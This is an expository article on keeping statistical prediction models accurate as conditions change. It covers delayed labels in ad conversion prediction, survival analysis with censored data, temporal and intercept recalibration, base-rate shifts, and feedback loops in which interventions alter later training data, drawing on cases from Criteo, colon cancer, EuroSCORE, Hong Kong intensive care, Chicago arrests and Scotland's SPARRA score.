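At Twitter, Ktena and colleagues took the second route by using importance weighting, which gives some training records more influence than others to make up for a distorted sample. Their system predicts whether a user will click on a video advertisement. Each time it shows an ad, it immediately adds a "no" record to the training data, and if the user clicks, it adds a "yes" record for the same showing. With 100 showings and 10 clicks, the data contain 100 "no" records and 10 "yes" records, so the apparent click rate is 10/110, or 9.1%, instead of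 the true 10%.

They found two ways to undo this:

- **Calibration.** Train as usual and convert each prediction b to b/(1 − b). Here 0.091/0.909 gives back 10%.
- **Weighting.** Give each "yes" a weight of 1 + p and each "no" a weight of (1 − p)(1 + p). The 10 records marked "yes" then count as 11 and the 100 marked "no" count as 99, which again makes 10%. Nobody knows p in advance, so the method uses the model's current prediction.

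In a week-long test on live traffic, both corrections brought in about 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests and about 23% more clicks than training without a correction. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, so the gain in normal use may have been smaller. A third method did equally well on stored data but became unstable after two days of live use.

The full correction in the Criteo and Taobao table combines weighting with a waiting window. Gu and colleagues distinguish this window from the longer attribution window, during which a purchase still counts as a result of the click. Each click enters the training data when the waiting window closes and again when its outcome is final, whether "yes" or "no". Because every click appears twice, the mix of clicks doesn't change, whereas Twitter's method adds extra copies only of cases that end in a "yes".

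With a waiting window of one day, 5% of the clicks in the example would be labeled "yes" in the first copy and 10% in the second, or 7.5% overall. Weighting each "yes" by 10/7.5 and each "no" by 90/92.5 restores the true rate. The weights differ from click to click, so the method needs a second model to predict which clicks will have a late purchase. In a live test at Alibaba, where the outcome was adding a product to the cart, the corrected model raised that rate by 8.5% compared with the frozen one.

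Companies that retrain once a day or once a week can correct the labels directly. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) do this in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*. They take all clicks that had not led to a purchase by some earlier date, check which of them have led to one since, and train a model to predict which ones will. They then apply the model to the current data and replace each "no" with the probability that it will become a "yes".

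On three weeks of Criteo data, this correction raised AUROC from 0.8208 with uncorrected labels to 0.8403, compared with 0.8441 for the true outcomes. The correction has the same trade-off as the original problem, on a smaller scale. The best pretend date was about a week back, because too few of the late purchases had arrived with a more recent date, and the correcting model was out of date with an earlier one.

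### When the outcome is an amount

Advertisers increasingly want to predict how much a customer will spend, which makes the labels harder to complete. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 7.16 million Taobao clicks that led to at least one purchase. More than half of these clicks led to several purchases. Only about 40% of the money spent within seven days came from immediate purchases, and just over 60% had been spent after a day, so a label recorded too early understates the amount.

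They trained models on the first 50 days or so and tested them on days 57 to 82:

| Model | AUROC | Predictions within 20% of the true amount | Average log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.8035 | 24.9% | 0.8220 |
| Updated daily, after a seven-day wait | 0.8055 | 25.6% | 0.8125 |
| Updated at each purchase, amounts so far | 0.8165 | 25.0% | 0.8079 |
| Updated at each purchase, corrected amounts | 0.8235 | 26.1% | 0.7523 |

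Retraining every day on complete amounts raised AUROC by only 0.002 over a model left unchanged for weeks. Retraining on incomplete amounts improved the ranking more, but fewer predictions came close to the true amount than with the seven-day wait for complete amounts. The better choice depends on whether the advertiser needs to rank customers or predict how much they will spend.

The corrected model did best on all three measures. It uses the time since the click and the number of purchases so far to estimate how much more a person will spend, and adds this to the amount already spent. After seven days it trains on the real total and partly undoes what it learned from the estimate. It also uses a different network, with separate parts for people likely to buy once and people likely to buy again. Without the correction, that network had an AUROC of 0.8161 and an average log error of 0.8506,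 both worse than the ordinary network in the third row, so the gains on these two measures come from the correction. The new network did help predict the amounts, since 25.6% of its predictions were within 20% of the true figure even without the correction.

### Using each part of the delay as soon as it is over

Even if it takes a month to see all the purchases that follow a click, those made on the first day are known after one day. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, use this to avoid choosing between stale and immature data. They divide the delay into stretches and predict, for each one, the probability that someone who hasn't yet bought will buy during it. They train each prediction on the newest clicks for which that stretch is over.

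For the example with a 10% purchase rate, the stretches look like this:

| Stretch | Clicks without a purchase so far | Purchases | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Rest of the first week | 950 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Rest of the month | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |

The probability of never buying is 0.950 × 0.968 × 0.978 = 0.90, which matches the purchase rate of 10%. If the true rate then falls to 9%, one day later the first probability drops to 4.5%, the other two stay the same, and the overall prediction becomes 9.5%. The error is half a percentage point, compared with 1 point for the month-old model and 4.5 points for the model trained on day-old clicks.

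The multiplication works only if each stretch leaves out people who have already bought. Tejera Vicente and colleagues build this rule into the training. In their tests, the method did about as well as an importance-weighting method, so its advantage is more in showing when a purchase is likely than in accuracy.

### Outcomes that take years

A model that predicts whether a cancer patient will be alive in ten years needs training data from patients diagnosed at least ten years ago. Those patients received the treatments of their time, and the ten-year wait for outcomes from more recent patients can't be shortened.

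The records of newer patients still contain some information, but it is difficult to use. A woman who was diagnosed three years ago and is alive today has survived for at least three years. Statisticians call her record censored because the observation stopped before the outcome was known.

Suppose a registry has followed ten yearly groups of 1,000 patients each, the newest for one year and the oldest for ten. In every group, 50 patients die in each year after diagnosis, so the true ten-year risk of death is 50%. The registry contains 2,750 deaths and 500 people who have lived for ten years. The other 6,750 patients are alive but haven't reached ten years.

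Counting those 6,750 patients as survivors repeats the mistake made with the day-old clicks and gives a risk of 27.5%. Leaving them out gives 2,750 deaths among 3,250 patients, or 85%. A patient diagnosed two years ago can have a settled outcome only by dying, so keeping only the settled cases selects people who died quickly. The deaths in the registry also come too early, on average in the fourth year after diagnosis, while the average over the full ten years is between the fifth and the sixth. A lender that trains only on closed loans similarly selects the young loans that defaulted quickly, unless many borrowers repay early.

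Survival analysis avoids both errors by counting each patient for as long as the registry has observed them. It calculates the risk of dying in the first year among everyone observed for that year, then the risk in the second year among those still alive and under observation, and so on. Here the first two risks are 50 in 1,000 and 50 in 950. Multiplying the chances of surviving each of the ten years gives the correct ten-year survival rate of 50%.

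This works as long as survival isn't changing. If treatment has improved, the first-year risk is averaged over a decade of patients, many of whom had the older treatment, so new patients will do better than the model predicts.

### Period analysis and temporal recalibration

Period analysis uses only the follow-up that falls within a recent stretch of calendar time, such as 2004 and 2005. A patient diagnosed at the start of 2004 counts for the first and second years after diagnosis, while one diagnosed at the start of 1996 and still alive eight years later counts only for the ninth and tenth. The resulting ten-year survival estimate combines years from different patients, but all of it reflects recent care. The method applies the same idea as the stretches of delay in advertising, over decades instead of weeks.

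The drawback is a smaller dataset. *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions* (Booth, Riley and colleagues, 2020) used records of 48,861 Americans diagnosed with colon cancer between 1996 and 2005, of whom 12,040 died of it in that time. Only 2,900 of these deaths occurred in 2004 and 2005. With fewer deaths, the uncertainty about the effects of age, tumour stage and the other inputs roughly doubled.

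Booth and colleagues therefore proposed temporal recalibration, which uses the recent data only for the part of the model that most needs them. The model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx),

where h(t) is a patient's risk of dying at time t after diagnosis, among those still alive. The baseline h₀(t) is shared by all patients, and βx adds up the effects of the patient's own characteristics. The procedure is short:

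1. Fit the whole model to all patients, old and new.
2. Keep the effects β.
3. Estimate the baseline h₀(t) again, using only follow-up from the recent window.

The models were tested on 5,601 patients diagnosed in 2006. The standard model, fitted to all the data, underestimated ten-year survival by 5.6 percentage points. Temporal recalibration reduced the error to 3.1 points, and period analysis reduced it to 3.2. The remaining error is probably due to survival improving further after 2005, which no model fitted by then could include. All three models ranked patients equally well, with a c-index of 0.788.

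A second test in the same paper bears directly on retraining. Booth and colleagues fitted a model to patients diagnosed between 1986 and 1995 and compared several ways of updating it with data up to 2005. The error is the gap between predicted and observed ten-year survival for the patients of 2006. (These models don't include tumour stage, which the early records lack.)

| Effects of patient characteristics | Baseline | Error in percentage points |
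|---|---|---|
| 1986–1995 | 1986–1995 | 12 |
| 1986–2005 | 1986–2005 | 8 |
| 1996–2005 | 1996–2005 | 5 |
| 1986–1995 | 2004–2005 | Less than 2 |
| 1996–2005 | 2004–2005 | Less than 2 |
| 2004–2005 | 2004–2005 | Less than 2 |

Training on all twenty years of data worked better than leaving the old model unchanged, and training on only the last ten worked better still. Keeping the old model's effects and updating only its baseline worked better than either. The updated model's average predictions were indistinguishable from those of the model whose effects were estimated from the newer patients, so re-estimating the effects did not improve the average predictions.

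That holds only while the effects stay the same. If a new drug helped only patients with advanced tumours, the effect of tumour stage would change, but a model with only a new baseline would predict better survival for all patients. Booth and colleagues suggest comparing the effects estimated from all the data with those from the recent window. For colon cancer they were close. The effect of the most advanced stage, for example, was 2.98 in the full data and 2.92 in the window, on the scale of βx.

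Booth, Mozumder and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* (2023), with much less data and with deaths from other causes included. They fitted the models to 4,683 patients diagnosed between 1995 and 2004 and used a recent window of three years. For patients diagnosed in 2005, the standard model overestimated the ten-year risk of death from any cause by 2.8 percentage points, temporal recalibration by 1.3 and period analysis by 0.5. The last two figures are too uncertain to show that period analysis was better than temporal recalibration.

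Choosing the width of the window again involves a trade-off between more data and more relevant data. A two-year window gave better calibration than a three-year window, but less certain estimates. A one-year window left only 45 colon cancer deaths among the patients diagnosed within it, and period analysis, which has to estimate every effect from the window, began to overfit.

Even at three years, period analysis underestimated the oldest patients' risk of dying from colon cancer. The full data contained 532 people aged 85 or over, but many had died before the window opened, which left 315 for period analysis. Temporal recalibration, which estimated the effect of age from all 532, came closer to what happened.

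## When the base rate changes

For the colon cancer patients, a model that kept the old effects but used a new baseline predicted as well on average as one re-estimated from scratch. Any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome can be updated in a similar way, and this helps most when the base rate has changed.

A model retrained on pooled old and new data adjusts slowly to a change in the base rate. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients died over 36 months, then 5% died over the next four, equally busy months. A model retrained on all 40 months, with no input that indicates the date, learns an average risk of (36 × 10 + 4 × 5)/40 = 9.5%. The old model's average was 10%, so retraining has removed only a tenth of the five-point error. If the death rate stays at 5%, the pooled average will reach 7.5% three years after the drop and 6% after twelve years.

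Gradual changes cause the same problem. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year window, a model trained on that window is calibrated to the middle of it, so it is already two and a half years out of date on its first day of use. The simplest remedy they mention is to add calendar time as an input, but this suits a steady trend better than a sudden drop. A straight line through the hospital's 40 monthly death rates predicts 8.1% for the next month. If nobody refitted the line, its predictions would fall below 5% after about four years and keep falling.

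### Correcting the odds

When only the base rate has changed, there is no need to retrain at all. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a risk of 40% means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. By Bayes' rule, the odds of death for a patient with inputs x are

P(x | death)/P(x | survival) × π/(1 − π),

where π is the base rate. In a pure base-rate shift, the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, so only the second fraction changes:

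new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)].

When the base rate falls from 10% to 5%, the base odds fall from 1/9 to 1/19, so every patient's odds should be multiplied by 9/19, or about 0.47. A prediction of 40% becomes odds of 0.67 × 0.47 = 0.32, which is a risk of 24%. Halving the prediction would give 20%, which is too low. The model retrained on all 40 months would still predict a risk of about 39% for this patient.

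The correction also works for the blood pressure example near the start, in which the death rate fell from 20% to 10%. It lowers the model's predicted risk from 50% to 31% for patients with low blood pressure and from 6% to 3% for everyone else, and these corrected figures are the true risks in the second year.

Multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to their logarithm. In a logistic regression, that added constant goes into the intercept, which raises or lowers every prediction together. The correction doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can repair calibration but can't improve discrimination.

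### Estimating the new rate without outcomes

The formula needs the new base rate, which label delay can hide for months. (Immature labels can also make the rate seem to fall when it hasn't.) Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published a way around this in 2002. It uses only the new patients' inputs and the old model's predictions:

1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate.
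2. Correct every new patient's prediction to the estimated rate, using the formula above.
3. Take the average of the corrected predictions as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving.

In the blood pressure example, 26% of the second year's patients have low blood pressure. The estimate falls from 20% to 17.4%, then to 15.6% and 14.3%, and eventually settles at the true rate of 10%.

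This method relies on the old model's probabilities having been right when the model was new. Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola proposed a method in 2018 that needs only yes-or-no predictions and their known error rates. Suppose the model flags everyone with low blood pressure. In the old data it flagged 80% of the patients who died and 20% of the survivors, and now it flags 26% of all patients. The new rate must satisfy

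0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.26,

so π is again 10%.

Estimates of the death rate are less precise when patients' outcomes are unknown. Solving the equation means dividing by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which magnifies any chance variation in the share of flagged patients. Here, about six patients with unknown outcomes provide as much information about the death rate as one patient with a known outcome. If a model barely separates the two groups, the divisor is near zero and the estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

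Both methods estimate the death rate from the mix of patients. If a new treatment halves deaths among patients who look exactly like last year's, the inputs don't change, and both methods still estimate 20%.

The odds formula can fail even when the new rate is known exactly, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Suppose instead that the treatment works only in patients with low blood pressure and saves 100 of the 160 who would have died. The overall death rate falls from 20% to 10%, as before. The true risk is now 19% with low blood pressure and still 6% without it, but the formula gives 31% and 3%, so the model needs to learn a new relation between blood pressure and death.

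### One number or a whole model

Once some recent outcomes are known, intercept recalibration is a more robust correction than the formula. It keeps the old model but resets the intercept so that the predicted number of outcomes among recent cases equals the actual number. It assumes only that the odds of the outcome have changed by the same factor for every combination of inputs, so the mix of patients can change in any way. A full refit doesn't need that assumption, but it has to re-estimate every coefficient.

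By a standard approximation for large samples, estimating k numbers from n cases adds about k/(2n) to the log loss on new cases. With 456 recent patients, that is 0.001 for an intercept and 0.016 for 15 coefficients. These figures match a real case in which deaths within a year of a lung transplant in the United States fell from 17.8% in 2007–2009 to 13.2% in 2010–2015. Predicting 17.8% when the true rate is 13.2% adds about 0.008 to the log loss. A refit on 456 patients would therefore add about twice as much log loss as the outdated rate, unless the coefficients had also changed a good deal.

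Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) ran this experiment in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They fitted a model to the 2,853 patients from the first period, then updated it every quarter on about 456 new patients, of whom about 60 had died. They tested each version on the next quarter's patients. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

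| Update every quarter | Numbers estimated | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.118 |
| Intercept only | 1 | 0.605 | 0.113 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.601 | 0.113 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.570 | 0.118 |

The slope stretches or shrinks all the predictions on the log-odds scale. The refitted model ranked patients worse than the old one and had the same Brier score. Its predictions were also far too extreme, as expected with 15 coefficients fitted to 60 deaths. When each refit used the latest two years of patients, AUROC rose to 0.602 and the Brier score improved to 0.113, the same as with intercept recalibration.

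None of these models was much good. Predicting 13.2% for every patient would have scored about 0.115, better than the old model and barely worse than the best of the updated ones. The updated models also learned from one quarter's patients before predicting the next quarter's, which no hospital could do, because one-year survival isn't known until a year has passed. With a realistic delay, frequent updating would probably have helped less.

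A statistical test for choosing how to update a model can select a refit when a simpler update would perform better. Jenkins and colleagues support continual updating partly by citing evidence that one such test can select a full revision even in small samples. Schnellinger and colleagues tried the same procedure, using it each quarter to choose between leaving the model alone, recalibrating it and refitting it. It selected a refit in five of 24 quarters, and its overall AUROC was 0.575, well below that of simply adjusting the intercept.

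A survey of American high-school students gives a better idea of how many outcomes a refit needs. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) fitted a score with 14 inputs, such as bullying, short sleep and drug use, to answers from 2015 and applied it to surveys from 2017 to 2023. The score identifies students who report a suicide attempt in the past year rather than forecasting future attempts, but the updating problem is the same.

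The unchanged score still ranked students well (AUROC 0.852 to 0.860), but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys. Refitting on 250 new answers, about 25 of which reported an attempt, lowered AUROC by roughly 0.04. Intercept recalibration did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions of the experiment. It still required a fair amount of data, even though it estimates only one number. The recalibrated score met the researchers' standard for good calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 answers, and in at least 92% with 2,000.

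Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, reached a similar conclusion for deaths after a heart attack. They updated an existing model on samples ranging from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 patients with 700 deaths. They advise re-estimating coefficients only when the sample is fairly large, and even then pulling the new coefficients towards their recalibrated old values. This is a compromise between the two methods, because the new data can change an effect, but a larger change needs stronger evidence.

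### Heart surgery

By 2011, the heart surgery model EuroSCORE was predicting nearly three times the actual death rate, but this drift was not the pure base-rate shift that a base-rate correction assumes. In a pure shift, a useful model's average prediction moves in the same direction as the death rate, but less far. EuroSCORE's average prediction rose while the death rate fell, because patients were getting older and sicker while surgery was improving fast enough to more than offset the added risk.

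An estimate based on the inputs alone would have shown a rising death rate. Even with the true death rates for 2001 and 2011, the odds formula would have cut the odds by only about a third. Because the patients had become riskier, updating a model that was correct in 2001 would have meant cutting its predictions by about half.

*Cardiac surgery in older patients* has figures that show whether one correction could have served everyone. It follows two age groups from 2002 to 2016:

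| Age and year | Average EuroSCORE prediction | Deaths | Deaths divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79, first year | 7.9% | 5.1% | 0.65 |
| 70–79, last year | 10.6% | 3.0% | 0.28 |
| 80 and over, first year | 14.2% | 8.9% | 0.63 |
| 80 and over, last year | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.29 |

The ratio fell by almost the same amount in both groups, so regularly updating a single intercept for both would have removed most of the error at these ages.

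Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let each effect in the model change over time. The effect of an urgent operation stayed fairly stable, but poor left ventricular function and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to add less risk than they did in the original model. Adjusting only for the change in the base rate would therefore not have worked equally well for every kind of patient. Hickey and colleagues conclude that risk models for heart surgery need either periodic refitting or continuous updating. Their data came from a national registry, so they could estimate many more coefficients than a single hospital could.

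Surgeons later got a new model, EuroSCORE II. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* compared it with its predecessor on 2,296 patients at a Dutch hospital, 55 of whom died. The new model's AUROC was 0.871, against 0.761 for the logistic version of the old one. Adjusting the old model's intercept could not have produced that gain. However, a simpler version of the old model, which adds up points for each risk factor, scored 0.840. With only 55 deaths, the difference between 0.871 and 0.840 is too small to show which model is better.

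The new model has not been perfectly calibrated either. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* reports that, across 103,404 Dutch operations, quarterly deaths ranged from 50% to 95% of the number EuroSCORE II predicted. According to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, researchers have recently developed a EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate the predictions for current patients.

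### Intensive care in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's public hospitals use APACHE IV to compare actual and expected deaths in their intensive care units. Ling, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and outcomes of patients admitted to adult intensive care units*, checked the formula on 133,858 admissions. In 2008 it predicted that 24.3% of patients would die, and 19.7% did. In 2018 it predicted 21.9%, and 14.3% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.883 and 0.897 with no trend.

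The predictions and the deaths fell together, unlike in heart surgery, and that pattern fits a base-rate shift better. It doesn't prove there was one, because slightly healthier patients and better care would produce much the same pattern.

The yearly figures make a simple backtest possible. For each year from 2009 to 2018, one can scale the formula's average prediction by the ratio of actual to predicted deaths in earlier years, and compare the result with the actual death rate:

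| Correction | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Average ratio of all earlier years | 1.1 |
| Last year's ratio | 0.6 |

Correcting with a single number removed about nine tenths of the error in the average. The correction based on all earlier years was too high every time, for the same reason that pooled training is slow to adjust. A correction also goes out of date if it isn't updated. With the 2008 ratio, the prediction for 2018 would be 17.7%, more than three points too high.

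A locally trained model can do more than recalibration can. Zhao and colleagues found that theirs had a Brier score of 0.0827, against 0.1033 for APACHE IV, and an AUROC of 0.907, against 0.875. Recalibrating APACHE IV couldn't have closed the gap in AUROC. It would have closed some of the gap in the Brier score, but they compared their model only with the uncorrected formula, so we can't tell how much.

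### Arrests in Chicago

Courts and social services use similar models to predict who will commit a crime, and often leave them unchanged for many years. New York City, for example, used one tool from 2003 to 2020 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested how such a delay can affect predictions, using data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. Its models were trained on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrests between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied to people born in the mid-1990s. Arrests in Chicago had fallen steeply in the meantime.

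A model with six classic risk factors, including sex, race, self-control and family poverty, overpredicted the younger group's risk of arrest by 89%. With 35 inputs, including more details about the person, family and neighbourhood, the overprediction was still 56%. Adding whether someone had been arrested at 17 or 18 also reduced the error, but predictions of arrest from 19 to 24 were still 67% too high with the classic factors and 35% with the full set. Adding more neighbourhood data or leaving out drug arrests made almost no difference.

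Adding more inputs didn't solve the problem because the two generations differed mainly in the world in which they became adults, including how the police worked, and childhood measurements could not capture that. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021), an earlier study of the same people, supports this explanation. It grouped them by how their arrests rose and fell with age. Compared with the younger generation, the older one had about three times the odds of following a path with a moderate number of arrests rather than almost none, and more than four times the odds after adjusting for sex, race, self-control, family welfare receipt and immigrant background.

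Montana and colleagues argue, with some evidence, that an intercept correction would not be enough. When they fitted the classic model separately to the younger group, the intercept fell from −0.77 to −1.70, which by itself would turn a predicted risk of 40% into 21%. The effects of sex and self-control hardly changed. But having a single parent mattered much more than before, and having an immigrant parent went from lowering the risk to raising it.

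Their comparison of rankings is less convincing. Only about half of the younger people whom the old models ranked in the top quarter of risk were also ranked there by models trained on the younger group. Montana and colleagues attribute this to social change, because different methods trained on the older group agreed with one another much more closely. But those methods shared the same training data, and two models trained on different small samples would disagree somewhat even if nothing had changed.

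They also did not test the old model with a corrected intercept. The correction would have removed the average error, and with so few people to learn from, the corrected model might have predicted as well as a refitted one. However, the overprediction varied by race, from 67% for Black participants to 122% for the combined group of white and other participants, so one constant may not suit everyone. Some of that variation would appear even if only the intercept had changed, because lowering the intercept reduces small risks by a larger proportion than large ones.

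### Changes that reverse

Many of the trends behind the fall in arrests have since stopped or reversed, according to Montana and colleagues. A correction that was right for people born in the 1990s could therefore be wrong for those born later.

Pooled training adapts slowly, which is an advantage when a change is temporary. Suppose the hospital's death rate is 10% for 36 months, doubles during a six-month epidemic and then returns to 10%. For a patient whose true risk is 40% again, a model refitted on the epidemic months alone estimates 60%, a model trained on all 42 months estimates 44%, and the model from before the epidemic estimates the correct 40%.

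The Covid-19 pandemic produced an error of this kind in New York. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes models developed for patients at the hospital group Northwell Health. Of the early patients used to build and first test the models, 23% died within 28 days, compared with 11% of the 25,677 who came later. When the main model was left unchanged, its predictions for the later patients were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points, although it ranked them by risk almost as well as before.

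The hospitals had no earlier Covid-19 model to go back to, but they didn't need to start again. Adjusting only the intercept, whenever the average error in the latest 2,000 patients exceeded three points, reduced the error to 2.1 points. For a second model, a boosted-tree model, either adjusting the intercept or refitting reduced the error to 1.5 points, but refitting also lowered AUROC from 0.762 to 0.749.

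In the student surveys, an older model seems to have become right again. The 2015 score overestimated the average risk in 2017, 2019 and 2023, but Ma and colleagues do not report that it did so in 2021, which suggests that it was about right that year. If so, a score corrected to fit 2019 would have been too low in 2021, and one corrected to fit 2021 would have been too high in 2023. Possible reasons for the change include the pandemic and the timing of the 2021 survey, which took place in the fall instead of the spring.

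In Hong Kong, figures reported by Ling and colleagues show that a correction based on 2015 data would have predicted the 2017 death rate better than one based on 2016 data. Actual deaths were 71% of APACHE IV's prediction in 2015, 67% in 2016 and 70% in 2017. Correcting APACHE IV's 2017 prediction with the 2015 ratio would have given a death rate of 16.0%, and with the 2016 ratio 15.1%. The actual rate was 15.8%. The dip in 2016 is only about two or three times the size of the chance variation in a single year's ratio, so it may not have been a real change.

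Frequent correction can worsen a model's calibration even when the base rate is stable, because each new estimate adds some noise. In the simulations of *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the unchanged model's average prediction drifted away from the true rate when the event rate rose or fell, and updating fixed this. But when the event rate was constant, the updated models were less well calibrated than the unchanged one.

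## Training data altered by the earlier model

An outcome can also become rarer because people act on a model's predictions. If a model predicts that a patient will probably need emergency care, and a doctor acts on the prediction and prevents the emergency, the records show a high-risk patient who stayed well. A model trained on those records then predicts that similar patients are at low risk.

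Suppose a region has 1,000 frail patients, each with a 40% risk of an emergency admission within a year. Regular visits from a nurse would cut that risk to 10%, which is the risk for everyone else. The loop then runs like this:

1. The health service trains a model on records from before anyone used a score. It predicts 40% for the frail patients.
2. Doctors arrange visits for everyone with a predicted risk above 20%.
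3. Only 100 of the frail patients have an emergency admission that year, instead of 400.
4. The health service retrains the model on that year's records, in which frail patients do as well as everyone else. The new model predicts 10% for them.
5. Doctors see a low risk and stop the visits. The next year, 400 frail patients have an emergency admission.

Testing both models on the same later patients favors the wrong model here, although such a test is normally fair. While the old model is in use, it predicts 400 admissions among the frail patients, the new model predicts 100, and 100 occur. The new model's prediction is accurate only because doctors are still acting on the old model's predictions.

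Training on pooled data from several years delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. A model trained on one year without visits and one year with them predicts a 25% risk for frail patients, which is high enough for the visits to continue. After another year of visits, the pooled average falls to 20% and the visits stop.

None of this happens if acting on a prediction has no effect on the outcome. For example, a hospital that uses admission forecasts only to staff its wards doesn't change which children need a bed.

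### Two different risks

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe the problem as a confusion between two quantities. The first model, ρ_0, estimates E[Y|X], the risk of outcome Y for a person with inputs X. Its replacement estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ_0(X))],

where "do" means that someone calculated the first score and gave it to people who could act on it. In the example, the two quantities are 40% and 10%, and both models estimate them correctly. But the 10% holds only while the first model is in use, and installing the second model ends that.

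To follow the loop over many retrainings, Liley and colleagues divide the inputs that affect risk into three groups. Some are fixed, such as age (x^s). Doctors can change others, such as current medicines (x^a). The model doesn't observe the rest, which might include blood pressure (X^ℓ). A function f gives the risk from all three, while g^a and g^ℓ describe how doctors change the second and third groups after seeing a score. Each new score then depends on the one before it:

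ρ_e(x^s, x^a) = E[f(x^s, g^a(ρ_{e−1}, x^a), g^ℓ(ρ_{e−1}, X^ℓ))] = h(ρ_{e−1}(x^s, x^a)).

The average is over the unobserved inputs. For a given patient, h maps the score that doctors see to the risk that results. Doctors give more help when the score is higher, so h always slopes downwards, and exactly one score equals the resulting risk once the model's own effect is included.

### Settling down or swinging back and forth

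Whether repeated retraining reaches that point depends on how strongly the risk responds to the score. If a one-point rise in the score always lowers the actual risk by clearly less than one point, each swing is smaller than the last and the scores converge. Liley and colleagues prove that if the risk near that point falls at least as much as the score rises, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they started exactly there.

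The table shows both results for the frail patients. In the gradual case, the share of patients who get visits is twice the predicted risk, so 80% of them get visits if the predicted risk is 40%. In the cut-off case, all of them get visits if the predicted risk is above 20%, and otherwise none do.

| Model | Predicted risk, gradual | Actual risk, gradual | Predicted risk, cut-off | Actual risk, cut-off |
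|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 16% | 40% | 10% |
| Second | 16% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Third | 30% | 22% | 40% | 10% |
| Fourth | 22% | 27% | 10% | 40% |
| Fifth | 27% | 24% | 40% | 10% |
| Eventually | 25% | 25% | Alternates | Alternates |

In the gradual case, retraining ends with a perfectly calibrated model and 250 admissions a year. Keeping the first model would have led to 160 a year, though its predictions would have looked badly wrong.

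Part of that difference is because the final model prompts fewer visits, which saves money. Liley and colleagues therefore also compare two scores that lead to the same spending on help. In their example, 42.8% of people have the bad outcome under the score that retraining settles on, compared with 42.3% under a cruder score. The gap is small, but it shows that a score can converge without making the best use of a fixed budget.

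They also show that a better method of fitting can produce a worse model. Their simulation has two inputs and 100 training cases. The first model is crude and predicts a risk of 73% if the inputs add up to more than zero and 20% otherwise. The second is a logistic regression, which has the right form for these data. If nobody intervenes, the average error in the predicted probabilities is 0.124 for the crude model and 0.056 for the regression. But if the regression is fitted to data collected while people act on the crude model's predictions, its error is 0.215 measured against the untreated risks, and still 0.197 measured against the risks while the crude model is in use.

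The regression does badly because it models risk as rising smoothly with the inputs, and the interventions have broken that pattern. Extra help lowers the risk of people just above zero from about 50% to 20%, while losing help raises the risk of people just below zero to 86%. Few real interventions are that powerful, so the example shows what can happen rather than what usually does. The convergence results are also idealised, because they assume that every model estimates its target perfectly and learns only from the newest records, and that nothing else changes in the meantime.

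### Scotland's emergency admission score

Several of the same researchers then met the problem in practice. SPARRA is a score that Scotland's public health agency calculates every month for almost the whole population. It predicts who will have an emergency admission within a year, and family doctors can look up a patient's score when they plan care. The agency fitted version 3 in 2012 and used it for a decade without updating it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on the records of about 4.8 million people.

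They trained a static model with a cut-off date of May 2014 and tested it at five dates from May 2015 to May 2017 to find out how long the new version would last. AUROC did not decline significantly when each person's score was recalculated from their latest records. When the researchers instead calculated the scores once and kept them, discrimination and calibration gradually worsened. The agency planned to recalculate version 4's scores every month without regularly retraining the model.

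The test is good evidence that up to three years of staleness did little harm. It can't show whether replacing version 3 is safe, because doctors could see version 3 throughout, so any effect of their actions was present in both the training and test data.

Version 4 predicted better, with an AUROC of 0.799 against 0.781 for version 3. Among the 50,000 people it rated most at risk, about 4,000 more were later admitted to hospital or died than among version 3's top 50,000. However, this comparison also took place while doctors could act on version 3's predictions. If version 3 flagged someone and a doctor kept them out of hospital, that prediction counted as an error. Some of version 4's lead may therefore come from doctors preventing admissions that version 3 had predicted, and nobody can tell how much.

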